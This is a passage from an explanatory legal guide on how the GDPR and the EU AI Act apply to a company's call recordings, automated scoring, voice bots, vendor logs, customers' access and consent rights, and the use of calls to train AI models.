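The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score. The credit agency would have no duty to give one because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

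The energy supplier's model produces a similar label, "risk of non-payment: high". Suppose it gives this label to 1,000 customers who ask for a payment plan, and agents refuse 970 of them. The agents formally decide, but the label determines the result almost every time, much as the score did in SCHUFA. If agents read the file, listen to the customer and refuse only 550, the supplier has a better argument that people are deciding.

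The comparison isn't exact, because the supplier both calculates the score and refuses the plan, so the gap that worried the Court would not arise. The dispute would be about whether the agents' involvement was real. A 2022 report by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 70 decisions and other documents from courts and regulators. Its *Conclusion* lists factors that courts and regulators consider, including the organisation around the decision and the training of the staff involved. An agent who has thirty seconds per case and must justify every departure from the score is unlikely to count as a meaningful check.

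Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* concludes from SCHUFA that Article 22 can now reach service providers that produce scores for others. This affects vendors that sell risk scores from their own databases. A vendor that only runs the supplier's model on the supplier's instructions remains a processor, and the supplier has to comply with Article 22.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a customer does not have to invoke it. Automated decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, she can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a person review it. The company must also tell her that it makes such decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

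Article 22(4) further restricts the use of health data. The model may not base such a decision on the father's dialysis unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, suitable safeguards must be in place. The restriction applies even if the model uses the information in the family's favour.

The supplier would have trouble showing that automated refusals are necessary for its contracts, because its agents can decide on payment plans. It could offer automated decisions to customers who explicitly choose them, let the model grant plans that meet fixed criteria, and pass every other request to an agent with the authority to approve it. Customers would then not have their electricity cut off because of an automated refusal.

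Accounts differ on whether Budapest Bank made automated decisions. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH found it did, on the view that software only had to contribute to a decision, and calls that view questionable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's report, NAIH concluded early on that "no direct decision-making is made" and did not pursue Article 22. The second account is more convincing because NAIH's summary does not list Article 22 among the infringements. A bank can therefore receive a record fine for analysing calls even if it makes no automated decisions.

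### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of call centres that use voice recognition to track their employees' anger. The ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions in the same way, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains.

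The difference is awkward for call centres, because both voices are on the same line. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines deal with this only briefly, requiring that "no employees are being tracked" and sufficient safeguards. If the supplier records each speaker on a separate channel, it can send only the customer's channel to the emotion software. If both voices are on one channel, it would first have to separate them reliably.

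The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. A model that rates an agent's empathy at 2 out of 5 from a transcript is therefore not covered, but software that derives the same score from her tone of voice probably is, since the Commission treats attitudes as emotions for this purpose. The difference is hard to justify from the agent's point of view, because either score can lose her a bonus. Legislators adopted the ban partly because they doubted the science of reading emotions from faces and voices, and those doubts apply less directly to words. The GDPR does not distinguish between text and voice here, and either score is profiling of an employee. NAIH required a separate balancing test for the bank's staff because they depend on their employer.

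The Future of Privacy Forum also identifies unclear cases. Software that only detects a raised voice does not infer an emotion, but using that result to label the speaker angry does. It is also uncertain how the ban applies to a transcription tool that offers mood detection as a secondary feature. The supplier can avoid this uncertainty by switching mood detection off for its agents.

Emotion recognition on customers is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to inform people.

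| What the company does | AI Act rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers agents' emotions from their voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Infers customers' emotions from their voices | Must inform callers | 2 August 2026 |
| Infers customers' emotions from their voices | Must meet the high-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Scores agents' performance from transcripts | Probably high-risk, as an employment use | 2 December 2027 |
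| Offers a bot that talks to customers | Must make clear that it is an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Generates a synthetic voice or text | Must add a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |

### Telling callers that they are talking to a machine

A customer who calls about her bill may now reach a voice bot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires such a system to make clear that she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. They aren't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

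According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a voice system can comply by telling callers aloud, at the very start of the conversation, that they are talking to an AI system. Calling the bot an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions. For example, "You are talking to an AI system, not a person" would be enough, but "Hello, I'm Emma, your assistant" would not. The Commission expects extra care where callers may include elderly people, as they may at almost any energy supplier.

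The duty covers only AI systems that interact directly with people. A menu that plays fixed answers when callers press a key is not an AI system, and a model that drafts text for a human agent to check and send probably does not interact with the customer directly. The GDPR still requires the supplier to tell the customer about that use of her data.

The provider is responsible for the announcement. This is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A business that licenses a ready-made tool is a deployer, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains. A supplier that commissions a bot and runs it under its own brand may itself be the provider. For emotion recognition, the deployer must inform people, so the energy supplier cannot leave that notice to its software vendor.

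Providers must also mark synthetic speech and text so that other software can detect it. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Stephenson Harwood note an exception for output that stays inside an organisation behind safeguards such as access controls. This exception should cover call summaries that only employees see.

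Goodwin put the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 of the AI Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can combine its AI Act and GDPR notices, but complying with one law does not satisfy the other. If Budapest Bank ran its software today, a sentence about emotion analysis in the greeting would meet the AI Act's duty to inform, but the bank would still need a legal basis for the analysis under the GDPR.

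### Vendors, prompts and logs

Few companies run language models entirely on their own machines. When the energy supplier sends a transcript to a vendor's model, the vendor is normally its processor. Their Article 28 contract must limit the vendor to the supplier's instructions, bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality, require appropriate security and let the supplier carry out audits. The vendor may bring in another company, such as a cloud host, only with the supplier's authorisation and on equivalent terms. The supplier may choose only vendors that offer sufficient guarantees, so it must check a vendor's practices before signing.

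For language models, the contract should also limit how long the vendor keeps logs of prompts and answers. A prompt typically contains the instruction, the transcript and whatever the system has looked up about the customer, and the vendor may log all of it with the answer. If the supplier sends 100,000 transcripts a month and the vendor keeps its logs for 30 days, the vendor holds about 100,000 conversations at any time. The duty to delete data when the service ends is not enough, because the service may run for years. The limit for logs should not exceed the period for which the supplier itself may keep the calls.

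The supplier's developers often keep test logs of prompts and answers to find out why a model gave a wrong reply, and these logs may remain long after the supplier has deleted the recording and the transcript. The supplier should therefore set a deletion date for these logs, as it does for audio.

Logs become more sensitive when people read them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI pays contractors to rate its chatbot's replies to real users. The reviewers do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the chatbot's memory of a user, which sometimes reveals where that person may live. OpenAI first filters out personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for the conversations of users who opt in.

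The report concerns ChatGPT users, and a business contract may exclude human review. The energy supplier has to check this, because a filter that looks for names and account numbers would not remove "the machine that Dad needs at night", and a reviewer could read it. If the contract allows reviewers, the supplier should know who employs them, where they work and what they see. If they work outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply.

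The supplier must also tell its customers who receives their data. Constantin cites the 2025 judgment *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that the duty to inform applies when the controller collects the data and depends on the controller's position, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone. The supplier must therefore include the vendor in its notice even if it sends the vendor only transcripts without names.

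If an agent pastes a call transcript into a private chatbot account to get a quick summary, the customer's data go to a company with which the supplier has no Article 28 contract, and that company's reviewers may see them. According to CMS, NAIH's recent review of Hungarian banks covered controls against such "shadow AI". A ban in the staff handbook may achieve little if the approved tool is slow, so the supplier would do well to provide one that agents want to use.

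### When the vendor trains for itself

A vendor remains a processor if the energy supplier instructs it to fine-tune a model on selected calls for the supplier's use alone. Under Article 28(10), it becomes a controller if it decides to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its general model.

As a controller, the vendor needs its own legal basis. It cannot rely on the supplier's, because the supplier's interest in answering its customers does little to justify the vendor's use of the calls to improve its product. The vendor must also inform the people in the calls under Article 14 and deal with their objections, although it has never had contact with them and may not know who they are. It could ask the supplier to pass on a notice, but the supplier would then have to explain to its customers why another company wants their conversations.

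A contract clause that lets the vendor use data "to improve our services" does not solve these problems, because the customer is not a party to the contract. The company that hands over the calls also needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose for doing so. If it signs without checking either, both companies may be in breach of the GDPR.

But "improvement" can mean several things. A vendor that investigates why the supplier's summaries contain wrong amounts is still performing the service. Counting requests and measuring response times may not require the content of calls. Scanning prompts for misuse is harder to classify, because it protects partly the supplier and partly the vendor and its other clients. The supplier should ask the vendor to list each use separately, and should exclude any that involve training models for anyone else.

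The pending reform of the GDPR would leave processors' duties in place. The Council wants pseudonymised data to stop counting as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned, but Cornelißen reports that companies processing data on someone else's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR. A vendor that hosts the supplier's model would therefore keep its Article 28 duties even if the transcripts contained no names.

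## How can a customer get access, object or withdraw consent?

A customer can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask what a company did with her call, which she usually needs to know before she can contest it. The company must confirm whether it processes data about her, give her a copy of that data and explain the processing, including its purposes, who receives the data and how long the company will keep it.

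The energy supplier's customer can ask for the recording without filling in a form or giving a reason. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), a company may set up a preferred channel for requests but must also accept requests sent to its other official contact points. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short summary of the guidelines, adds that staff should pass on a request that reaches a person's usual contact at the company. The customer therefore makes a valid request if she tells the agent that she wants the recording or types this into the supplier's chat window.

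The customer's motive is currently irrelevant, so the supplier may not refuse access on the suspicion that she wants the recording for a dispute. The guidelines give the example of a dismissed employee collecting evidence against the employer. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice took the same view of a patient who wanted his dental records so that he could hold the dentist liable. The Digital Omnibus may narrow this rule.

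The supplier must answer without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months over a complex request if it tells the customer about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The first copy is free even if it is expensive to produce, and the guidelines give the recording of a telephone conversation as an example of such a copy.

The supplier has one month to answer a request for a copy but keeps the recording for only three months, so the recording may be deleted before the supplier replies. Suppose the supplier records the customer on 14 January for its quality sample and its software will delete the file on 14 April. If she asks for a copy on 10 April, the supplier has until 10 May to reply, but the software will delete the file four days after her request unless someone intervenes. The guidelines require companies to prevent this, so the supplier should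 first suspend the deletion. If she asks on 20 April, the recording has already been deleted and the supplier only has to tell her so.

### Why a bank found only one call

On 29 January 2024 a customer of the Spanish bank BBVA in Italy received a call that seemed to come from the bank, during which someone transferred €9,999 out of his account. He rang customer service that evening and later asked for the recordings. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 luglio 2025* (2025) describes how the bank handled his request.

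The customer complained to the Italian authority in November 2024, and the authority wrote to BBVA in January 2025. The bank then told his lawyer that it had found only one call, which began at 20:58 and contained only noise, and asked whether he might have used another number. He had not, and BBVA found the other calls when it searched again. BBVA said it sent him those recordings on 7 February 2025, at least three months after his request.

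BBVA used several outside firms to answer calls, and each could see only the calls it had handled. The firm that searched for the recordings should have asked a team inside the bank to look for the rest, but didn't. The bank also explained that its head office had stopped outside firms from handling recordings in January 2024. Arranging an exception that let the Italian customer service send them out then took about a year.

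The authority fined BBVA €100,000 for missing the deadline and for failing to tell the customer in time why it had not complied. The failure affected only one person, and the authority gave the bank credit for its cooperation and clean record, but it also took account of the bank's revenue. BBVA has since introduced a cross-check between the outside firms.

Limiting each firm to its own calls is sensible, because fewer people can listen to them. But someone has to be able to search all the recordings when a customer makes a request. For example, an energy supplier with two call-centre contractors, a transcription vendor and a data team needs one person to send every request to all of them and check that they have all replied.

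### Whether an agent's privacy can justify a refusal

In August 2025 a customer of Enel Energia, an Italian electricity and gas supplier, asked for the recording of a call he had made two days earlier. Enel refused seven weeks later, relying on Article 15(4) of the GDPR, under which a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others.

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 28 maggio 2026* (2026), Enel argued that the agent had repeated his name and staff number several times. Its contract with the call-centre company provided for recording only to assess service quality, so the agent could expect that nobody would give the recording to a customer. Enel also feared that the customer might complain to the agent's employer, which could lead to disciplinary action.

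The authority found the refusal unlawful. The call was purely professional and dealt only with a gas contract, so Enel could have masked the agent's name and staff number, altered his voice and sent the rest. It could also have sent a transcript without the details that identified him. The authority gave Enel 30 days to comply.

Enel's argument about the recording's purpose would have left customers with almost no right of access, since hardly any company records calls to give customers copies. Its concern for the agent has more merit, because although the customer had already heard the agent's voice and name, he could play a recording to other people or post it online. But a customer who says that a particular agent promised her a fixed price may need the name. The EDPB's guidelines require a company to demonstrate the harm to the other person in the specific case, so the supplier should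 decide what to mask call by call rather than automatically altering every agent's voice.

### The audio, the transcript and the labels

The EDPB accepts a transcript if it contains all the information and does not change its content. A machine transcript can fail that test, for example if the speech recogniser wrote "fifty" where the customer said "fifteen". If the supplier sends her only the text, she cannot prove the error and have it corrected. Either someone must check the transcript against the audio before the supplier sends it, or she should get the audio as well.

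Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* quotes the Court of Justice's test, under which a person can obtain extracts or even whole documents if she needs them to exercise her rights effectively. A customer who complains that an agent was curt could therefore argue that she needs to hear the call, since the transcript does not record the agent's tone.

The copy must also include what software has added to her file, such as the summary, the mood score and the label "risk of non-payment: high". Under the guidelines, indicators of creditworthiness are personal data, and a company may have to explain codes. If the file contains only "NPR 3", the supplier must tell her what that means. The supplier also may not correct or remove embarrassing entries before replying. She is entitled to the data as they stood when it received her request, even if they are wrong or the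 supplier should never have had them.

### What the reply must say about training

The explanation that comes with the copy should tell the customer whether the supplier has used her call to train a model. Article 15 entitles her to know the purposes of the processing, and the EDPB expects a company to update its standard wording and tailor it to the person asking. "We may use calls to improve our services" would be too vague. A useful reply might read: "In March we used a transcript of your call of 14 January, without your name and account number, to train the software that drafts our agents' answers. The transcript is still in our training set, which we will delete on 31 December."

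The reply should also name the vendor that fine-tuned the model, not just refer to "our IT partners". In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a person can ask for the identity of the actual recipients of her data, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

It is less clear what the supplier must tell a customer if it has already deleted the training set. It has no copy left to give her, and Article 15 refers to data that a company is processing now. But in *Rijkeboer* (2009), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that the right of access had to cover past recipients, because people could not otherwise find out whether a disclosure had been lawful. The same reasoning supports telling a customer about a training run that has finished. This would take the supplier little effort if it kept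 a list of the calls it used.

A customer can also ask more than once. Someone who requested a copy in February, before the training, has a good reason to ask again in April. The guidelines allow more frequent requests where a company's data change often.

### Withdrawing consent and objecting

Once the customer knows about the training, she may want it to stop. Which right she has depends on the supplier's legal basis, which she may not know. The supplier should therefore treat "I don't want you to use my calls for AI" as a valid request and work out itself which rule applies.

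| | Withdrawal of consent (Article 7(3)) | Objection (Article 21(1)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Consent | Legitimate interest or a public task |
| Reasons | None | Grounds relating to her particular situation |
| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims |
| Earlier processing | Remains lawful if the consent was valid | Remains lawful if the company's interest justified it |
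| Deletion | Required unless another legal basis covers the data | Required unless the company's grounds prevail |

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. IMY (2024), the Swedish data-protection authority, dealt with a complaint that Warner Music's website asked for consent in a prominent banner but had no equally prominent way to withdraw it. A telephone customer has the same problem if she consented by pressing a key but must send a signed letter to withdraw. The supplier could let her withdraw through the telephone menu, any agent or a switch in her online account.

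If a customer withdraws consent, the company cannot claim a legitimate interest in the same training instead. The EDPB's guidelines on consent rule this out, and rightly, because the customer's choice would otherwise have made no difference. The company may still keep data that it needs for another purpose with its own legal basis, such as the passage of the conversation in which the customer accepted a payment plan.

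Objections take more work. The customer might write that the call reveals her debts and that she fears the assistant will repeat them. While the supplier considers her objection, she can require it under Article 18 to stop using the call. To resume, the supplier must show compelling grounds, which will be difficult for one call out of the 6,000 in the training set. It would have a better argument if hundreds of callers with the same regional accent objected and, without their calls, the assistant could no longer understand people who speak that way. Even then, the supplier would have to explain why its staff could not record some sample calls in that accent.

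The supplier would lose most of these disputes, so it may as well let everyone opt out without giving reasons. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, LinkedIn's users can object to the use of their data for AI training with a switch in their account settings. The Commission also requires LinkedIn to report within five months on how well its safeguards work. An energy customer may have no online account, so the supplier needs a telephone option too.

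### What the announcement promised

Under the Danish guidance, a company can record calls for staff training on the basis of either consent or legitimate interest with an opt-out. The announcement a caller hears therefore determines what she can demand months later. The table gives four announcements the energy supplier might use.

| Announcement | If she changes her mind later |
| --- | --- |
| "Press 1 if we may record this call to train our staff." | If she pressed 1, she can withdraw without giving reasons, and the supplier must delete the recording |
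| "We are recording this call to train our staff. Press 2 if you do not want this." | If she did nothing, she has no consent to withdraw, but she can object and give her reasons |
| "We are recording this call to train our staff. Press 2 or tell us at any time if you do not want this." | She can opt out without giving reasons, because the supplier said so |
| "We will now record your agreement to the payment plan as proof." | She can object, but the supplier may keep the recording while it needs it for a possible claim |

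The GDPR has no article requiring a company to keep a promise of this kind, but two of its rules have much the same effect. Article 5 requires fair and transparent processing, and offering callers an opt-out and then asking for reasons is hard to call fair. The supplier has probably also counted the opt-out as a safeguard when weighing its interests against the callers', so it may lose its legal basis if it stops honouring the opt-out.

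### One call from January to September

Suppose the supplier relies on consent. On 14 January, once the payment plan is in place, the agent asks the customer whether the supplier may use the recording and a written copy until 31 December to train the software that drafts agents' answers. The agent also tells her that she can withdraw consent at any time, as Article 7(3) requires. She agrees, and the supplier saves her answer as proof and cuts the passage about her father's dialysis from the training copy.

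On 3 March, a vendor acting on the supplier's instructions fine-tunes the model on 6,000 calls, including hers, and nothing she does later makes that training run unlawful.

On 12 May she withdraws her consent. The supplier must stop using the call for training and delete the data it held for that purpose without undue delay. It must tell her by 12 June what it has done.

| Copy | What must happen after 12 May |
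| --- | --- |
| Audio | Delete it, except the passage in which she accepts the instalments |
| Transcript | Delete it, with the same exception |
| Annotations | Delete corrections and quality labels made for training; the note about the payment plan stays in her account file |
| Training set | Remove every entry made from her call before anyone uses the set again |
| Vendor's copies | Instruct the vendor to delete them, including any in its logs, and to confirm that it has done so |
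| Backups | Delete them, or let them expire soon and make sure that nobody restores her call |

Backups are a common weak point. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 data-protection authorities examined how companies carry out erasure. They found problems with backups and anonymisation, among other things, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). Article 17 makes no exception for backups and sets no separate deadline for them. If the supplier overwrites its backups every 30 days, her call will be gone by 11 June. If it keeps them for a year, it needs a list of deleted calls so that it can delete them again whenever it restores a backup.

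The supplier trains the model again on 7 September. If the data team starts from the folder it saved in March, a deleted call can end up back in the training data. On the day of the run, the team has to compare the folder with the current list of withdrawals and make sure the customer's call is excluded.

The law is less clear if a customer withdraws consent while a training run is in progress. Fine-tuning software often goes through the whole dataset several times, using the customer's words again on each pass. Read strictly, Article 7(3) makes every pass after the withdrawal unlawful. The GDPR provides no grace period, though the supplier could argue that it cannot reasonably restart a run for one call. The supplier can avoid most such cases by keeping runs short and checking for withdrawals between passes.

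It is also unclear whether the supplier may keep using the March model after 12 May. That depends on whether the model still contains her data and, if so, whether anyone can remove them. The same uncertainty applies to the September run if it starts from the March model's weights.

### Following one person through the datasets

These deletions are possible only if the supplier can find the customer's data. Suppose it turns each call into eight question-and-answer pairs. The 6,000 calls then produce 48,000 entries, which the software shuffles before training. The eight entries from her call don't contain her name.

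The usual solution is to give every call a random number and attach it to everything made from that call, including the audio, the transcript, each of the eight pairs and any variations that software generates from them. A separate table, open to very few employees, links the numbers to customer accounts. The supplier also keeps a list of the numbers used in each training run. When the customer withdraws consent, an employee looks up her account, finds the number and removes every entry with that number.

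A customer's choice also has to reach the systems that use her data. MLex's *BBVA’s Italian arm faces €5.5m GDPR fine over failed marketing opt-out* (2026) reports a second and much larger fine on BBVA. A customer opted out of marketing in the bank's app but continued to receive it because of a technical disconnect between the app and the customer-management system. The Italian authority found that the bank had mishandled the objection and failed to answer it. The energy supplier would repeat this error if a switch in the customer's online account changed her profile but not the data team's list.

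The supplier might prefer to destroy the table that links calls to customers, so that fewer people could identify them. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a company to keep identifying data just to comply with the regulation. If the supplier can show that it cannot identify a person, Article 12(2) allows it to refuse that person's requests for access, erasure or objection, unless they supply details that make identification possible.

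This exception does not mention withdrawal of consent under Article 7(3). A supplier that trains on the basis of consent must also be able to prove who consented, so it should keep the table as long as it keeps the training set. A supplier that relies on legitimate interest has more freedom, but destroying the table would break any promise it made to let customers opt out at any time.

### Unknown callers and shared calls

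Some callers have no account. If a man who rang from a withheld number to ask about tariffs requests his recording, a search by name will not find it. The supplier should ask him for the date, approximate time and subject of the call. It should not make a voiceprint and compare it with the whole archive, because answering his request would then involve processing biometric data about thousands of other callers.

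Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine. DataGuidance reports that the Greek authority fined the ambulance service EKAB €20,000 after it dismissed a caller's request as repetitive, abusive and incomprehensible. EKAB should have asked for more information to confirm who the caller was. The authority ordered it to hand over copies of the recorded calls and fined it another €10,000 for failing to tell people about its updated privacy policy.

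The opposite problem arises when several people use one account. If the customer's former husband is still the account holder and asks for "all calls on my account", the supplier must not send him the call in which she describes losing her job. Holding the account does not prove that he made the call. The supplier can check the name given at the start of each call or ask him when he made his calls. If it reasonably doubts his identity, it may ask for more proof, but only as much as it needs.

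The father can also ask for access. His name may not appear in the customer's file, but the supplier can find the passage if he provides the account number and the date. His copy should contain what the customer said about his illness and leave out her debts. Her copy can include the remark about the dialysis machine, because she made it.

The agent's rights can conflict with the customer's. If the agent successfully objects to the use of her answers in training, the supplier has to drop the question-and-answer pairs entirely, because the questions are no use for fine-tuning without the answers. If the customer wants the recording deleted while the agent needs it to contest a warning for rudeness, the supplier may keep the relevant part for that dispute under Article 17(3), but must still remove the call from the training set.

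## Do redacted transcripts and trained models still count as personal data?

A transcript without names usually still counts as personal data, and a model trained on such transcripts sometimes does too. Recital 26 of the GDPR sets the test for both. Information is anonymous, and therefore outside the regulation, only if nobody can connect it to a particular person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The likelihood of identifying someone need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

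### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose the energy supplier deletes the customer's name, address and account number from the transcript of her call. The text still describes a woman who has lost her job, whose father uses a dialysis machine at home, and who agreed to a payment plan. If one call in 2,000 mentions home dialysis, one in 20 ends in a payment plan and one in 50 mentions a lost job, the supplier can expect very few calls a month with all three:

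100,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.05

This assumes that the three details are unrelated. People who lose their jobs ask for payment plans more often, so the true figure is higher, but her transcript is probably still the only one that month with all three details.

A person can be identified in law without being named. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying a person means distinguishing her from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat her differently. The supplier could identify the customer by searching its account files for payment plans agreed on 14 January by households with medical protection from disconnection. A neighbour who knows about the dialysis machine could identify her without the files. The guidelines are a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft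 guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The draft treats data as anonymous if they meet three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of details about one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data.

Data that fail one criterion may still prove anonymous after further analysis. The customer's transcript is unlikely to, because it fails all three. Its combination of details is unique, her account file records the same payment plan, and a reader can infer kidney disease from "the machine that Dad needs at night". Software can make such inferences too. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which contextual clues sometimes revealed personal attributes without any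 direct identifier. The EDPB expects AI agents to make this kind of analysis cheaper, and recommends that companies periodically reassess their anonymised data.

The supplier can anonymise transcripts much more effectively by cutting text than by masking identifying details. "When does the night tariff start?" and "At ten o'clock" reveal nothing about who asked, and an assistant for routine questions may need little else. But if even 50 of the 48,000 entries in the training set still identify someone, and the supplier does not handle them separately, the EDPB regards the entire set as personal data.

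Anonymising the calls is itself processing, so it needs a legal basis and, where the calls mention illness, an exception under Article 9. The supplier also has to describe the result accurately. The EDPB's draft tells companies not to call data "de-identified" or "anonymous" while people remain identifiable, which rules out promising "anonymised transcripts" in a privacy notice when the software has only deleted names.

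### Comments passed on under a code

The leading judgment on coded data arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They registered with proof of identity and later answered seven questions in an online form. The form gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who read the comments could not see who had written them, but the SRB kept the information linking the codes to people.

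In June 2019 the Single Resolution Board (SRB) passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the information needed to identify who wrote them. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. The EU's General Court annulled the finding because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The CJEU set aside that judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but courts interpret its matching provisions in the same way as the GDPR.

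The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the content, purpose and effect of each comment. By the same reasoning, if a customer tells the energy supplier that its tariffs are a swindle, her remark would relate to her, but it would be personal data only if someone could also identify her.

The Court rejected the EDPS's view that coded data are personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote the comments in some other way, such as by cross-checking them against other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

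It did not have to, because the duty to name recipients depends on the controller's position, and the SRB could identify every author when it collected the comments. The Court explained that people need to know who might receive their data to decide whether to hand it over.

The second condition will be harder to meet with telephone calls than with the comments the SRB collected. The SRB's form left limited space for answers about a bank valuation, whereas in a ten-minute call a customer may mention a village, an employer, an illness and a date.

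### The same transcript in different hands

After *EDPS v SRB*, the same transcript can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The table shows how the judgment and the EDPB's draft apply to a transcript from which the supplier has removed names and numbers.

| Who holds the transcript | Whose means of identification count | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier | Its own, including its account files | Personal data |
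| A vendor that fine-tunes a model on the supplier's instructions | The supplier's | Personal data |
| A university that studies regional accents for its own purposes | The university's | Anonymous if nobody there can realistically identify callers |
| Anyone who downloads the transcripts after the university publishes them | Those of all likely readers, including neighbours and journalists | Personal data |

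The last row also affects the university. According to the Court, if an organisation passes seemingly impersonal data to people who can identify someone from them, the data become indirectly personal for that organisation. A contract that forbids the university to try to identify callers helps only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

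The vendor's row is open to dispute. The Court did not say that a processor must adopt its client's perspective. A vendor could point out that the Court was willing to consider whether Deloitte itself could identify people, even though the EDPS had stressed Deloitte's contract with the SRB. The EDPB bases its rule on the purpose of the GDPR, because without the rule a company could remove its customers' data from the regulation's protection by outsourcing the work. The EDPB's view is the better one, because otherwise the processor contract in Article 28 would lapse when the client followed good practice and removed the names. The member states' negotiating position on the GDPR reform would confirm the EDPB's view.

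### The EDPB's test for models

A model contains no transcripts that anyone can read, so the same test is harder to apply. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must examine each one. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model;
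- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Whether a trained model counts as personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries. Both assessments must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who gain access to the model without permission. An assistant that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one in a public chat window. Filters that block account numbers in the assistant's answers make it less likely that queries will reveal personal data, but they don't protect against someone who has copied the weights.

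Some models are clearly not anonymous, even without testing, because they are designed to reproduce information about a person. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. If the energy supplier gave its telephone bot the voice of one of its agents, the voice model would be personal data about that agent.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

Five months before that opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) took a very different position in a discussion paper. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. Its reasoning starts with tokens, the fragments into which software splits text before a model processes it. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that express how tokens relate to one another. In some contexts, "ller"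 is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", the ending that would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort.

On this view, the numbers describe patterns of language and contain no statement about a woman called Mia Müller. The paper contrasts them with the information in the Court of Justice's earlier cases, such as internet addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers, which each had a targeted link to a person or to her property. The paper argues that tokens and weights have no such link and so do not "relate to" anyone, which means it does not matter whether someone could use them to identify a person.

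If a trained model does not contain personal data, storing it would not count as processing personal data, and a customer could demand access, correction or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs, not for the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) still requires a legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data and recommends synthetic data where it is good enough.

Other authorities disagree about whether a model contains personal data. According to HmbBfDI, Denmark's authority wrote in October 2023 that a model is only the result of processing personal data and, like a statistical report, contains none. The French authority CNIL is closer to the EDPB, since its guidance on reusing research models distinguishes models that have stored personal data from those that have not. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating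 that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

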